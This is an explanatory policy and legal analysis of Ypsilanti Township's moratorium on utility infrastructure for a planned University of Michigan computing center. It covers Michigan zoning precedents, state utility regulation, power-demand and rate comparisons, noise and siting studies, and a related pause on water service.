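By April only one moratorium in the inventory had led to permanent rules. The city of Mason adopted a 90-day moratorium and then created a new zoning district for technology businesses, but residents suspended the new ordinance by petition and the city council repealed it. Howell Township's moratorium had a quicker result. A developer linked to Meta withdrew its application for a data center of roughly $1 billion in December 2025, a few weeks after the township adopted the moratorium. Local opposition was a serious obstacle for that developer because it needed the township to rezone more than 1,000 acres, whereas U-M needs no rezoning.

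Pittsfield Township, also in Washtenaw County, followed the intended course. Its board adopted a six-month moratorium on 20 November 2025. The resolution's stated reason, published in The Saline Post's *Pittsfield Township Considers Moratorium on the Approval Data Centers*, was that the zoning ordinance did not address data centers and developers were proposing them nearby. *Pittsfield Township passes new data center regulations* (Meerschaert, 2026) reports that the board passed permanent rules on 28 October 2026. That took more than eleven months, although Pittsfield had no pending application. The new rules cover data centers and "other high-resource-demand facilities," a category similar to the one in Ypsilanti Township's resolution.

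The City of Ypsilanti has also needed more time. The Eastern Echo's *Ypsilanti City Council continues data center moratorium discussion* (2026) reports that the council gave initial approval in September to a 60-day emergency ordinance so that it and the planning commission could finish new zoning rules. Councilmember Amber Fellows said the city could keep extending its moratorium until March 2027. She thought officials had worried too much about the legal risk of delaying data centers and too little about the risks to the community. The council had planned to take up the zoning change on 15 September but changed the item to a public discussion with no vote.

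Saginaw Township's permanent ordinance, which took effect on 16 November 2026, shows what new rules can require. Michigan Public reports that it limits data center noise to 40 decibels at the property line, about as loud as a quiet library. Buildings and equipment must be at least 500 feet from residential property, and developers must hold at least two community meetings. Ypsilanti Township says the Textile Road substation would be 500 feet from a housing community, so the same distance rule might not block it. The noise limit could be harder to meet, because transformers hum day and night.

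### Progress since August

The township has shown little sign of writing its own rules. Winters said in WXYZ's *Ypsilanti Township approves moratorium on large utility structures* that the township would "proceed with due diligence" during the pause, and a resident at the meeting understood that it would hire more attorneys. In late November, the township's web page on the dispute listed the board's other resolutions, the panel discussion of 19 November and an October resolution of support from the United Tribes of Michigan, but no draft ordinance on electrical infrastructure, no completed study and no extension of the moratorium.

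Officials may be working on an unpublished draft. But by then more than half of the 180 days had passed, and the planning commission still has to hold a hearing on any zoning amendment before the board can vote. Pittsfield's experience also suggests the township will need more time.

A 180-day extension would bring the pause to 360 days, longer than Orion Township's 300 and close to the point at which Michigan State University expects courts to become skeptical. If the board extended it by resolution, without having drafted any rules in the first six months, a judge would have more reason to compare it with Ellington Township's moratorium. The board could reduce that risk by adopting the extension as a zoning ordinance, with a public hearing and a waiver procedure, and publishing draft permanent rules at the same time.

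## Whether a township can hold up a utility's substation

Even a moratorium in the proper legal form would stop DTE only if the township has authority over the substation, which it probably does. No Michigan statute gives utilities a general exemption from zoning, and in 1969 the state Supreme Court ruled that they must follow reasonable local rules about where they build. But a township cannot ban substations entirely or regulate electrical safety, and U-M might be able to avoid the township's rules by owning the substation itself.

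### Who decides what

No single body approves everything a utility builds in Michigan.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Where a substation goes and how it fits with its neighbors | The township, through zoning |
| Whether lines can run along or across public roads | The township and the agency that manages the road |
| Electric rates and terms of service | The MPSC |
| The route of a long, very high-voltage transmission line | The MPSC |
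| How the substation connects to the transmission grid | The company that owns the lines |

ITC Transmission, which DTE sold in 2003, owns the transmission lines in southeastern Michigan. The moratorium covers transmission facilities as well as substations, so it could affect ITC if the center needed a new line.

Local governments cannot make the MPSC's decisions for it. The City of Detroit (2026) acknowledges that state law prevents it from imposing a moratorium on utility shutoffs, because the MPSC regulates them. In 2022 its council could only urge DTE to restore and extend a voluntary moratorium. Ypsilanti Township's moratorium has a better legal basis because it concerns land use.

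### Zoning and utilities

The township's authority comes mainly from the Michigan Zoning Enabling Act. One section lets local governments regulate land use to meet people's needs for energy, among other things. Another lists the state laws that take priority over zoning, including one on transmission lines and one on renewable energy, and bars townships from regulating oil and gas wells. Neither section exempts utilities in general. Under the reasoning in *Burt Township*, the boat launch case, that omission favors the township. Michigan State University Extension's guide likewise includes transmission lines, pipelines and railroads, but not substations, in its list of land uses that zoning cannot regulate.

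The leading case on utilities is the Michigan Supreme Court's *Detroit Edison Co. v. City of Wixom* (1969). Detroit Edison, the company now called DTE, was building a 345-kilovolt (kV) transmission line between its power plants in St. Clair and Monroe, on towers about 130 feet high. Four miles of the line would cross Wixom, a small city northwest of Detroit. In June 1965 the city council passed an emergency zoning amendment that limited towers to 100 feet and restricted lines that mainly served other places. Detroit Edison sued 15 days later.

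The company argued that only the MPSC could regulate it, because state law gives the commission "complete power and jurisdiction" over utilities. The Michigan Court of Appeals had already rejected this argument in *Detroit Edison Co. v. City of Wixom* (1968). It read the phrase as a general outline of the commission's field and found no specific power over the height of towers on private land. All six Supreme Court justices who heard the case agreed that cities could make reasonable zoning rules for electric utilities. The chief justice wrote that the commission represents people as users of electricity, while a city represents its residents in their many other concerns.

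Wixom still lost because Detroit Edison had vested rights. The company had spent more than $6 million and built part of the line under the old rules, so the city could no longer apply new ones to it. Four of the justices added that the city had acted hurriedly, that the amendment would make the company's land in Wixom almost worthless, and that a city could not block the towers purely because of how they looked.

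Like Wixom's amendment, Ypsilanti Township's moratorium was a quick response to one project, but DTE would have a much weaker claim to vested rights. U-M has bought the land, but the chief justice wrote that buying land for a planned use is not enough. Nobody has started building the substation. DTE could cite any money it has committed to equipment, because the four justices also counted about $25 million in purchase commitments for towers, lines and station equipment. Orders placed after August 2026 would help it less, since it would have known about the moratorium.

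The public need also differs from that in the Wixom case, where the appeals judges said courts should weigh local conditions against the wider need for electricity. Detroit Edison's line was to be the backbone of the region's grid, whereas the Textile Road substation would serve one customer. DTE could also move a substation within U-M's 144 acres more easily than Detroit Edison could have rerouted a half-finished line.

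DTE's best precedent is the Michigan Court of Appeals' *Detroit Edison Co. v. Township of Richmond* (1986). Richmond Township, in Macomb County, had adopted an ordinance requiring a special permit for extra-high-voltage lines. Detroit Edison challenged three of its requirements, which set a minimum corridor width, a minimum distance from homes and a noise limit. The judges struck down all three as attempts to regulate safety. The legislature had given the MPSC, the state's expert agency, power over the safety of lines along public roads but not on private land, so the judges reasoned that it could not have meant individual townships to have that power on private land. They accepted that a township could still regulate a line's location and route.

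*Richmond* is a problem for Ypsilanti Township, which planned to study noise and the distance to homes. The township could argue that a transformer's hum is a nuisance to neighbors, not a safety hazard, and that *Richmond* concerned transmission lines. The decision is also too old to bind later appeals panels. Still, a rule based only on appearance could fail under *Wixom*, and a rule about safety could fail under *Richmond*. The township would be safest with rules about location, such as which zoning districts allow a large substation and how well it fits the township's plans for the surrounding land.

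The township cannot ban substations altogether. In *Wixom*, the chief justice wrote that a city could not prevent all high-voltage lines any more than it could bar another legitimate business. A 180-day pause is not a ban, but it would begin to look like one if the board kept extending it.

### Consent for lines along public roads

The Michigan constitution gives townships a second kind of power over utilities. Under Article VII, section 29, a utility needs local consent to put wires, poles or other equipment in public roads, and a franchise, which is permission to do business in the township. The section also reserves to local governments the "reasonable control" of their roads. DTE already serves the township, so it presumably has a franchise and some general consent. The terms of both would determine what the township could still refuse.

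The substation is outside this rule because it would stand on U-M's land. New lines leading to it might cross or follow a public road, and the township could then have some control over them. But U-M chose the site partly because it is close to a main transmission line, so there may be few road crossings.

Oshtemo Township, near Kalamazoo, tested the limits of this power. Its ordinance required utilities to bury new lines where they crossed a public road and for 250 feet on either side. The MPSC had approved a project there with about seven miles of new line and a new transmission substation, according to the law firm Foster Swift. The Court of Appeals ruled that the state's approval took precedence because the constitution makes local powers subject to state law, according to the Michigan Municipal League (2017), an association of local governments. The Michigan Supreme Court (2017) reached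 the same result on the narrower ground that the burial requirement was unreasonable. It left open whether a reasonable rule about roads could have been upheld.

Ypsilanti Township could defend a refusal that protected a road or the people using it, but it would have trouble defending one meant to stop a computing center.

### State approvals that override zoning

The Michigan Legislature's *Electric Transmission Line Certification Act* (1995), or Act 30, now gives the MPSC final authority over lines like the one in Wixom. A large utility needs a certificate from the commission to build a transmission line that is at least five miles long and operates at 345 kV or more. The certificate overrides conflicting local rules, and a township cannot hold up the line with a zoning rule it adopts after the utility has applied.

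The Textile Road substation falls outside this requirement because it is not a line, and its connection to a nearby transmission line would be much shorter than five miles. The MPSC does sometimes approve a substation as part of a major line. T&D World's *MPSC Approves Construction for Two Electric Transmission Lines in Southern Michigan* describes a 55-mile, 345 kV line that includes a new substation. DTE's substation would lower the voltage for a single customer rather than form part of a long-distance transmission project.

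A less prominent part of Act 30 might help DTE. A utility can choose to apply for a certificate for a smaller line. The act defines a transmission line as all the structures, equipment and land "necessary to transfer electricity" at 100 kV or more. A substation of this size would probably receive power at 120 kV, a common transmission voltage in the region, so DTE or ITC could argue that the equipment on the substation's high-voltage side is part of a line.

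The township could answer that the transformers are there to lower the voltage, not to transfer power at 120 kV. The act also limits the MPSC to the powers listed in it. The commission might grant a certificate for the connecting line and some of the switches but leave the transformers, the equipment neighbors would hear, subject to zoning.

An optional certificate would be too slow to get around a 180-day pause. The applicant would first have to hold a public meeting in the township, and the MPSC would then have up to a year to decide. The township could take part as a full party, and the applicant could not start building the line before the decision.

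The certificate would be more useful against a strict permanent ordinance. The MPSC must approve a line if its public benefits justify it, its route is feasible and reasonable, and it poses no unreasonable threat to health or safety. The commission does not have to find that the line is necessary, according to *No showing of necessity is required to issue a certificate*, a summary of a Court of Appeals decision by the law firm Warner Norcross + Judd. A township that argued only that U-M did not need the power would therefore have a weak case at the commission.

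The state can also override zoning for large renewable energy projects under a 2023 law, Public Act 233 (PA 233). The MPSC can approve a project itself if local rules are stricter than the law's requirements on matters such as fencing, height and sound. Dozens of townships challenged the commission's interpretation of the law. On 20 November 2026 the state Supreme Court upheld most of it, according to WKAR's *Michigan Supreme Court upholds renewable energy law over townships' challenge*. But the court agreed with the townships that a local government can count as affected by a project even if it does not control the zoning there. The justices will hear arguments in January 2027 about how long local governments have to respond to developers.

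PA 233 does not cover the Textile Road substation. The law may cover a solar farm's own substation as part of the farm, but this one would deliver power to a computing center. It helps the township that legislators have now overridden zoning for major transmission lines and large renewable projects but not for substations that serve customers. If the township were delaying a large solar farm, the developer could eventually take the project to the MPSC, but DTE has no equivalent route for this substation.

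### DTE's duty to serve

DTE responded to the moratorium by saying it must provide "safe and reliable service" to everyone in the township. This duty comes with a utility's monopoly. Most customers cannot choose another electric company, so the utility must serve anyone who meets its terms. DTE could not use the township's opposition to nuclear weapons research as a reason to refuse U-M service.

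The duty does not exempt DTE from zoning, though the dissenting appeals judge in the Wixom case thought it should. He argued that a local government could not prevent a utility from building what it needed to provide the service the law required. He also warned that any of the about 250 townships and 500 cities and villages in Detroit Edison's territory could use zoning to threaten the power supply.

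The Supreme Court did not adopt his view. The MPSC itself had told Detroit Edison, when it approved the Wixom line, that the company still had to get the necessary local permits. Justice Eugene Black thought the commission could choose to override local zoning but had not yet done so. The chief justice wrote that the commission had no power to arbitrate between the utility and the city.

DTE's duty to serve would still influence a judge deciding whether the township had acted reasonably. DTE has to supply U-M somehow, so an indefinite refusal would be harder to defend than a rule requiring DTE to build the substation elsewhere on the site.

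### If DTE applied during the pause

If DTE applied in January 2027 for permission to build a substation, the township could refuse to process the application until the moratorium expired in mid-February. It could not lawfully reject every possible site, and it could not make approval depend on what LANL did with its computers, because that has nothing to do with how a substation uses land.

The approvals DTE would need depend on the township's existing ordinance. Local ordinances often permit "essential services," which include utility equipment, with little review. Wixom's amended ordinance did so for services to the city itself. If Ypsilanti Township's ordinance has a similar provision, DTE might need only routine approval, and this could be the gap Stumbo wanted to close.

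DTE's easiest response would be to wait. It could also sue in the county's circuit court, asking a judge to declare the moratorium void and order the township to consider the application. Its strongest argument would be that the board should have passed an ordinance, as the federal judge ruled in the Ellington Township case. It could add that the township had singled out one project and that parts of the planned study concerned safety. It would probably lose if it argued that only the MPSC can regulate utilities. Even if DTE won, the judge would be more likely to send the application back to the township than to approve the substation.

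DTE and U-M would gain little by going to the MPSC instead. The commission regulates DTE's rates and service, but it can override a township's zoning rule only by issuing a certificate. If U-M complained that DTE had failed to supply it, DTE could reply that the township was causing the delay.

DTE could also start building without applying and leave the township to sue. Michigan law treats a violation of a zoning ordinance as a nuisance that a court must stop, but the township might not be able to use that law to enforce a resolution. Building without applying would still be risky for DTE, because a judge could halt the work after the company had spent money on it. DTE also has to deal with the township on its ordinary work there.

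Any permanent rules the township adopted during the moratorium would probably apply to the substation, because DTE would have no vested right to the old rules until it had permission and had done substantial work. The moratorium is therefore much more useful to the township if the board adopts an ordinance before it expires. Otherwise, DTE can apply under the same rules that existed in August 2026.

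### Whether the substation shares U-M's exemption

U-M could try to keep the substation out of this process by claiming its own zoning exemption covers it. U-M owns the land, would pay for the construction and would be the only customer. In their July letter to Dingell, Grasso and Mason described the substation as a "dedicated DTE substation specifically for this facility."

Court decisions on county buildings give U-M some support. Michigan State University Extension explains that townships cannot zone these buildings or the ancillary uses indispensable to them, such as parking lots and light poles, though they may be able to regulate other secondary uses of the property. A computing center cannot run without electricity, so U-M could argue that the substation is indispensable.

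The comparison is limited because the county decisions depend on a statute about county buildings, and a county's own parking lot is very different from an industrial facility that a private company runs. These differences and the Volunteers of America decision give the township the better argument if DTE owns and runs the substation.

U-M would have a stronger claim if it owned and ran the substation. Some large customers buy power at high voltage and lower it with their own transformers. The township would then be trying to zone U-M's equipment on U-M's land. The moratorium might not apply, because it covers "major electric utility infrastructure" and U-M is not an electric utility. DTE or ITC would still have to build the connection, but a short connection would give the township much less to regulate.

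If U-M took over the substation from DTE, it would have to maintain the equipment and revise its plans with the utility. That would be inconvenient but probably affordable in a $1.25 billion project. The township's tactic therefore depends partly on U-M continuing to leave the substation to DTE.

It also depends on whether U-M's own exemption holds. If a court decided that LANL's 90 percent share meant the center was not a university project, U-M would find it hard to claim an exemption for a substation built only to supply it.

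### The parties' positions and the threat of a lawsuit

Winters has claimed only modest power for the township over DTE, telling Bridge Michigan, "We have certain areas that we can weigh in on." That is fair, since the law gives the township influence over the substation but not a veto.

After the vote, DTE and U-M told WXYZ only that they were studying the moratorium, and neither said whether it considered the moratorium valid. As of 20 November 2026, no news outlet had reported that DTE's lawyers called the planning study a pretext, though the lawyers could cite Stumbo's and Winters' remarks to argue this.

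Coverage over the same period reported legal threats but no lawsuit over the electrical moratorium. U-M had threatened to sue over the earlier water moratorium. After the regents approved the center, Michigan Public reported that the township said it would sue, and Winters said the board had authorized him to pursue "all legal means." He told WEMU that the township could challenge U-M's zoning exemption and try to force a study of whether the land contains an Indigenous burial ground. Neither action would depend on the moratorium.

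DTE has little reason to sue over a pause that is due to end months before construction of the center begins. Unless the board extends it, the moratorium may expire without any court deciding whether it was valid.

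## How much power the center would draw and what a substation study must cover

The electrical moratorium will give the township lasting influence over the substation only if a study supports permanent rules. So far, officials and journalists have mostly described how much power the center would draw. Power draw matters most for electric rates, which the township does not control. Neighbors would notice noise, lighting and power lines more, and those depend on what equipment DTE chooses and where DTE puts it.

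### The power figures and the homes comparison

U-M plans for the center to draw 50 MW at opening and 100 MW at full size, but the Ecology Center, an environmental group, cites state grant documents that put the need at more than 100 MW. WEMU reports that the substation would be 110 MW, which would give DTE about 10 percent more capacity than U-M's full-size figure.

Bridge Michigan compares the substation to 80,000 homes, but 110 MW would meet the average demand of about 161,000 typical DTE households, twice as many. A typical DTE household uses 500 kilowatt-hours a month, according to T&D World's *Michigan PUC Approves Additional $242.4 Million for DTE Electric Investments* (2026). Over a month of about 730 hours, that averages 0.68 kilowatts.

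Other estimates assume that homes use more. In WKAR's *Michigan data centers could require power equal to six nuclear plants* (2026), Erik Nordman, who directs an institute on utilities at Michigan State University, equates 1,400 MW with 1.1 million homes, or 1.27 kW each. The Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel Intervenes in DTE Data Center Case* (2025) compares the same load to more than 1 million average American homes, or just under 1.4 kW each. The American average is higher than DTE's partly because many homes elsewhere use electric heating or run air conditioning for more of the year. Bridge Michigan's figure of 80,000 homes is about right for 110 MW at the American average, or for 100 MW at Nordman's.

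These are all averages, and households don't use electricity evenly. On a hot afternoon, a home with air conditioning can easily draw 3 kW.

| Assumed demand per home | Homes equal to 50 MW | Homes equal to 100 MW | Homes equal to 110 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 kW (typical DTE household, average) | 73,000 | 146,000 | 161,000 |
| 1.27 kW (Nordman's comparison) | 39,000 | 79,000 | 86,000 |
| 1.4 kW (American homes, average) | 36,000 | 71,000 | 79,000 |
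| 3 kW (hot afternoon, assumed) | 17,000 | 33,000 | 37,000 |

Average demand is the right basis for comparing the yearly energy use of the center and the homes. Peak demand matters more for planning the grid, because DTE needs enough power plants and wires for the busiest hour. The center would run day and night, so it could add close to its full load to that hour.

U-M says the substation would serve only the center, so it would not supply these homes. It also would not generate power, so DTE would have to produce or buy the electricity elsewhere. Paying for the substation does not determine who pays for the power plants.

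WEMU also reports that 110 MW would equal the township's entire current use. That is plausible for the township's peak demand, but over a year the center would probably use much more than the township. The township's 56,000 residents live in perhaps 23,000 homes, which together would average about 16 MW at the typical use of a DTE household. If homes account for about a third of the township's electricity, as they do statewide, the whole township averages a little under 50 MW. By this rough estimate, the center would match the rest of the township when it opened and use about twice as much at full size. DTE could provide an exact figure from its meters.

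### "Less than one-tenth" of a commercial data center

U-M says its center would need less than a tenth of the energy of commercial data centers, which LeClaire reports as a comparison with a "typical" one. The claim holds for the data center that Oracle and OpenAI plan in Saline Township, also in Washtenaw County. The Michigan Public Service Commission's *MPSC approves DTE Electric energy contracts for data center* (2025) gives that project's demand as 1,383 MW, so U-M's center would use about 4 percent as much at opening and 7 percent at full size.

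Google's planned data center in nearby Van Buren Township would draw 1 gigawatt, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan regulators OK DTE contracts for Google data center* (2026). U-M's center would need 5 percent of that at first and exactly 10 percent at full size, so even in this comparison the claim would eventually be wrong by a small margin.

The comparison is misleading for smaller sites. Consumers Energy, Michigan's other large electric utility, had only one customer above 100 MW in November 2025, according to the Michigan Public Service Commission's *MPSC approves terms of service between Consumers Energy and data centers* (2025). The largest customer on its general rate for big businesses used 28 MW. The utility's data center rules can apply to a site as small as 20 MW if the owner's sites together reach 100 MW. U-M's center would use two and a half times as much power as a 20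 MW site when it opened and five times as much at full size.

The Michigan Public Service Commission's *MPSC approves siting settlement on Ingham County solar project* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the state approved special terms for very large customers of another utility, Indiana Michigan Power, starting at 50 MW. By that standard, U-M's center would count as a very large customer as soon as it opened. It would use far less electricity than the largest data centers planned in Michigan, but it would still be among the state's larger users.

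### Which costs the substation payment covers

A customer's electricity has three main costs: generation (power plants and fuel), transmission (the high-voltage network), and distribution (the local equipment that delivers the power). A substation for one customer is mostly a distribution cost. By paying for it, U-M would spare other customers the cost of equipment they don't use, even if the center closed early.

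Grasso and Mason went further in their July letter, promising that neither possible site would cause rate increases. They explained that Michigan bases rates on the cost of service, so the customers who cause a cost pay for it. But the MPSC applies this principle to classes of customers. It adds up the utility's approved costs, divides them among households, businesses and industry, and sets rates to recover each class's share.

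The cost of equipment that everyone uses is harder to assign. Suppose DTE builds a power plant because a few data centers have raised demand. If the MPSC divides the cost by each customer class's share of peak demand, households with a 40 percent share will pay 40 percent of the cost of a plant they did not need. In Planet Detroit, Shannon Fisk of the environmental law group Earthjustice warned that traditional cost allocation could shift data center costs onto other customers in this way.

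Dana Nessel, the state attorney general, has the same concern about DTE. She asked the MPSC to put large data centers in their own rate class, according to her office's *AG Nessel Seeks to Slash DTE's $474 Million Rate Hike Request* (2026). When her office asked DTE whether its methods would prevent cost shifting, the company replied that the term was unclear and ambiguous. A separate class would make cost shifting easier to see, but it might not include U-M's center if it covered only commercial data centers.

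U-M's commitments may also leave some transmission costs uncovered. Grasso and Mason said U-M would compensate DTE for new infrastructure, but ITC owns the region's transmission lines. If ITC had to strengthen its network for the center, it could normally recover the cost through charges that DTE passes on to all its customers. U-M has also pledged to pay "project-related infrastructure costs," which could include such upgrades, but it is less clear whether the pledge covers power plants. The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, aimed at the largest data center companies, expressly covers generation, delivery and grid upgrades. U-M could remove much of the doubt by promising the same.

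DTE Energy argues that large customers lower everyone else's bills, comparing the grid to a rented van that costs each passenger less when more people share it. It estimates that the Saline Township data center would reduce households' share of DTE's costs from 43 to 35 percent. Households would pay less overall only if DTE's total costs rose by less than about 23 percent.

The van comparison works while DTE has spare capacity. According to the law firm Mitchell Williams, DTE expected that its existing resources would not be enough in every season for the Saline Township project. It also said that later data centers would require new power plants or storage. WKAR includes U-M's center among the projects making up the next 3 gigawatts of demand.

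U-M's center would account for only about 3 percent of that demand, so its effect on bills would be small. If DTE built 100 MW of new capacity at an assumed cost of $2,000 per kilowatt, it would spend $200 million. Recovering a tenth of that each year from DTE's 2.3 million customers would cost each about 70 cents a month, even if U-M paid nothing. The rate increase that the MPSC approved in February 2026 added $4.93 a month to a typical household's bill. Rates are therefore a stronger reason to worry about data centers as a whole than to oppose this one.

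### What the state has required of larger customers

The MPSC has dealt with these risks mainly through long contracts and minimum payments. Michigan Public (2025) explains that without them, other customers could have to pay for upgrades if a data center closed or used less power than expected. A minimum billing demand makes the customer pay for a fixed share of the power it reserved, even if it uses less.

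| | DTE's general rate for large customers | Saline Township data center | Google data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of contract | 5 years | 19 years | 20 years |
| Minimum billing demand | 50–60% | 80% | 80% |
| Payment for leaving early | None stated | Up to 10 years of minimum charges | Enough to guarantee 15 years of minimum charges |

For U-M, the contract would matter most if LANL never moved in and U-M needed only about 10 MW for its own computing. If U-M had reserved 100 MW on DTE's general terms, it would pay for 50 to 60 MW for five years, and DTE might then have to recover the remaining cost of any new power plants from other customers. On terms like those for Saline Township, U-M would pay for 80 MW for 19 years or pay a large sum to leave the contract. These stricter terms would protect DTE's other customers but increase U-M's losses.

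Grasso and Mason mentioned long-term contracts in their letter but gave no terms for the center. The MPSC has approved a special contract between DTE and U-M before and could do so again. In December 2025, it also told DTE to propose standard terms for very large customers, and by August 2026 DTE's rates included a "Large Load Provision." If that provision applied to the center, DTE would have to cut the center's power before other customers' in a shortage. If it didn't, the center would be exempt from that rule, because the rule covers other new customers only if they use 500 MW or more.

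The commission has become more demanding in its decisions. It approved the Saline Township contracts without a full hearing but made DTE responsible for any costs the utility could not recover from the data center. In a petition for rehearing, the Michigan Attorney General (2026) objected that many of the conditions seemed to rest on DTE's assurances and might not be enforceable. Earthjustice's *Brief of Appellants* (2026) shows that environmental groups were still challenging the approval in August 2026.

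The MPSC reviewed Google's contracts in a contested case, which lets other parties demand documents and present testimony. Commissioner Katherine Peretick said the resulting terms covered generation, transmission, distribution and other costs. Google must also pay for up to 1,600 MW of renewable energy and 480 MW of batteries. Nessel had wanted a 90 percent minimum.

If DTE and U-M propose a special contract for the center, the township could ask the MPSC for a contested case and find out which costs U-M has agreed to cover.

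### Noise and backup generators

The University of Michigan estimates on its project page that the facility would produce 40 to 50 decibels of noise. The university plans to meet the limits it uses on its Ann Arbor campus, 61 decibels by day and 55 at night. Both limits are well above the 40 decibels that Saginaw Township allows data centers at the property line.

Decibels are logarithmic, so the differences are larger than they look. Each 10-decibel increase means ten times as much sound energy, which most people hear as about twice as loud. Noise at U-M's nighttime limit, which is 15 decibels above Saginaw Township's, would sound nearly three times as loud as Saginaw Township allows, and noise at U-M's daytime limit would sound more than four times as loud. The low end of U-M's estimate would just meet Saginaw Township's limit, and the high end would sound about twice as loud as that limit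 allows.

U-M does not clearly say whether its figure of 40 to 50 decibels applies at the property line or at 800 to 900 feet, where it compares the sound to a quiet indoor conversation. The distance matters because, in open air, sound from a single source falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. If the center produced 50 decibels at 850 feet, it would produce about 56 at 425 feet, which is above U-M's nighttime limit.

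U-M's estimate is for "the facility itself" and appears to leave out the substation, which Ypsilanti Township says would be 500 feet from housing. Transformers hum at 120 cycles a second, with some higher tones. The usual decibel scale for neighborhood noise gives low pitches less weight, so a steady hum can keep people awake even when the decibel reading looks acceptable. The sounds would also combine, so if the center and the substation each produced 50 decibels at a house, the total would be 53.

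The cooling system could change the estimate too, and U-M has not chosen one. Systems that save water by using outdoor air often need more fans, which add noise and use more electricity. At full size, the center would release nearly 100 MW of heat. Spread over its 124 acres, that is about 200 watts per square meter, slightly more than the area receives from the sun, averaged over a year. The wind would carry much of the heat away, but it is reasonable for township officials to ask about it.

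U-M has been inconsistent about whether the center would have combustion engines. Grasso and Mason wrote in July that the center would have no noise sources such as combustion engines because it would be fully electric. But U-M's project page describes backup generators for 10 percent of the load, or about 10 MW at full size. These generators would be combustion engines that burn hydrotreated vegetable oil, a renewable substitute for diesel.

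Backing up only a tenth of the load is still an advantage for neighbors. Commercial data centers usually have enough generators to keep all their computers running, while U-M's would probably support only essential equipment. U-M says the fuel reduces greenhouse gas emissions by up to 95 percent. That figure counts the carbon dioxide that the source plants absorbed as they grew, so it is a poor guide to the exhaust near the generators, which would still include nitrogen oxides and some soot. Emergencies would rarely require the generators, but operators have to test them regularly, so neighbors need to know how often, at what time of day and whether U-M's noise limits would apply.

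### Land, power lines, lighting and emergency access

The substation may not need all of its 20 acres, because DTE originally considered the six-acre parcel on Rawsonville Road suitable. A square 20-acre parcel is about 930 feet on each side, and a square six-acre parcel is about 510 feet. If the Textile Road parcel is roughly square and the township measured its 500 feet from the parcel's edge, DTE could put a six-acre yard on the far side, more than 900 feet from the housing. That would reduce the hum at the housing by about 5 decibels. Wetlands or the position of the transmission line might rule this out, but the township should ask DTE to show that they do.

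New transmission corridors could take up more land, although the main transmission line is nearby and the connection could be short. If the cleared strip were 100 feet wide, every 1,000 feet of line would take about 2.3 acres of a heavily wooded property. The trees are also the cheapest way to hide the substation, and clearing them in the wrong place could make it visible from the houses.

Lighting is easier to solve. DTE needs bright light for repairs at night but could use shielded lamps and keep most of them off at other times. The federal facility may need security lighting all night, and the township has less authority over it because the building belongs to U-M.

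Emergency access has received too little attention. Large transformers can each hold thousands of gallons of oil for insulation and cooling. Fires are rare but can burn for hours, and firefighters normally have to wait for the utility to disconnect the power. The site is near the Huron River, so it also needs a basin to catch leaking oil and contaminated water. The state grant that U-M cites for fire protection depends on the floor area of state buildings, so an outdoor DTE substation would add little or nothing to it.

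If the substation needs Ypsilanti Township's approval, the township could seek terms from DTE like those three Ingham County townships negotiated with the developer of a 90 MW solar project. That settlement, which the MPSC approved in August 2026, includes rules on noise, screening, lighting and tree clearing, a complaint process, and money for local fire personnel and first-responder training. The townships could negotiate because the developer needed state approval.

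The resolution also asks about existing customers, according to 404 Media. As U-M says, a dedicated substation would keep the center's load off the neighborhood's equipment. But the center and the neighborhood would still share a transmission network, and a supercomputer's demand can change by many megawatts within seconds when a large job starts or stops. DTE and ITC should show that such changes would not disturb the voltage in nearby homes.

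### What a sound study would measure

The study should begin by measuring noise at the nearest houses for several weeks before construction, especially at night. An engineer could then estimate the total noise from the center, transformers, cooling equipment and generator tests, with separate results for 50 and 100 MW and for low-pitched sound. DTE would need to supply its equipment list, a plan of the yard and possible routes for the lines. The fire department would need to review access and oil containment with DTE.

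U-M is already studying noise, vibration, air quality, lighting, stormwater and wildlife, but it does not expect to finish its site studies and design until March 2027, after the moratorium's first 180 days have ended. The township could ask for the data as U-M collects it and hire its own engineer to check the results, which would tell it more than waiting for a final report.

Comparing several substation locations on U-M's 144 acres would be the most useful step. A different location would be justified if it brought nighttime noise at the houses close to the existing level, or if it avoided cutting a corridor through wetlands or the trees that screen the site. Poor fire truck access at the planned location would also justify moving it. If the planned location performed as well as the others, quieter transformers, sound walls and better screening would be easier to justify than a move.

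The same findings could support permanent rules for all large substations, including which zoning districts allow them, how much buffer land they need and what an applicant must submit. A noise limit at the property line would help neighbors most, but under the *Richmond* decision the township would need measurements showing that the hum is a nuisance. A limit based only on megawatts would be harder to defend, because a 110 MW substation behind trees and 900 feet from the nearest house could disturb people less than a much smaller one across the street.

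## The earlier pause on water and sewer service

Four months before the electrical moratorium, the township tried to delay the center through its water and sewer service. On 15 April 2026, the township board unanimously asked YCUA, the local utility authority, to stop committing service to data centers for at least a year. The board held a special meeting solely on that subject. By the next day, YCUA had a nearly identical resolution on its own agenda, according to *Ypsilanti Township asks for YCUA's help to slow down U-M/Los Alamos project* (Meerschaert, 2026). YCUA adopted the pause on 22 April.

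The request came two weeks after the township board declared its opposition to a LANL facility anywhere in the township. *Ypsilanti Township Seeks Utility Pause for Data Centers* (Finch, 2026) describes a shift from broad opposition to a more targeted strategy. Planet Detroit reports that Winters told the April meeting that the resolution did not focus on any particular data center and that resolutions on noise and power use would follow. So the township was already planning to act on electricity in April, before U-M chose its site. This timing helps the township answer the charge that the August moratorium was a hasty reaction, but it also makes the two pauses look like parts of one campaign.

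### What the water moratorium forbids

The resolution, printed in the Ypsilanti Community Utilities Authority's *Board of Commissioners Meeting* (2026), applies to hyperscale and mid-sized data centers, artificial intelligence computing facilities and high-performance computing centers, regardless of how much water they use. It bars YCUA from connecting these facilities to its system, committing to expand its pipes for them or giving them preliminary approval.

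YCUA also cannot issue will-serve letters or capacity reservation agreements, which developers often need early in a project. A will-serve letter is a utility's written assurance that it will supply a site. A capacity reservation agreement sets aside a daily volume for a customer. WCPO's *Wilmington weighs 20-year water and sewer deal for Amazon data center* describes a proposed reservation agreement in Wilmington, Ohio. The city would reserve 613,500 gallons of water and 305,000 gallons of sewer capacity a day for Amazon, which would pay a reservation fee even when it used less.

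News reports usually call YCUA's pause a 12-month moratorium, but the resolution says "not less than 12 months" and keeps the pause in force until YCUA finishes six studies:

- water supply, including peak demand and drought;
- sewer and wastewater treatment capacity, including the temperature and chemical content of what the centers would discharge;
- the effect on other customers' rates;
- the upgrades that the centers would require, at their own expense;
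- environmental effects;
- emergency response and the system's ability to withstand disruptions.

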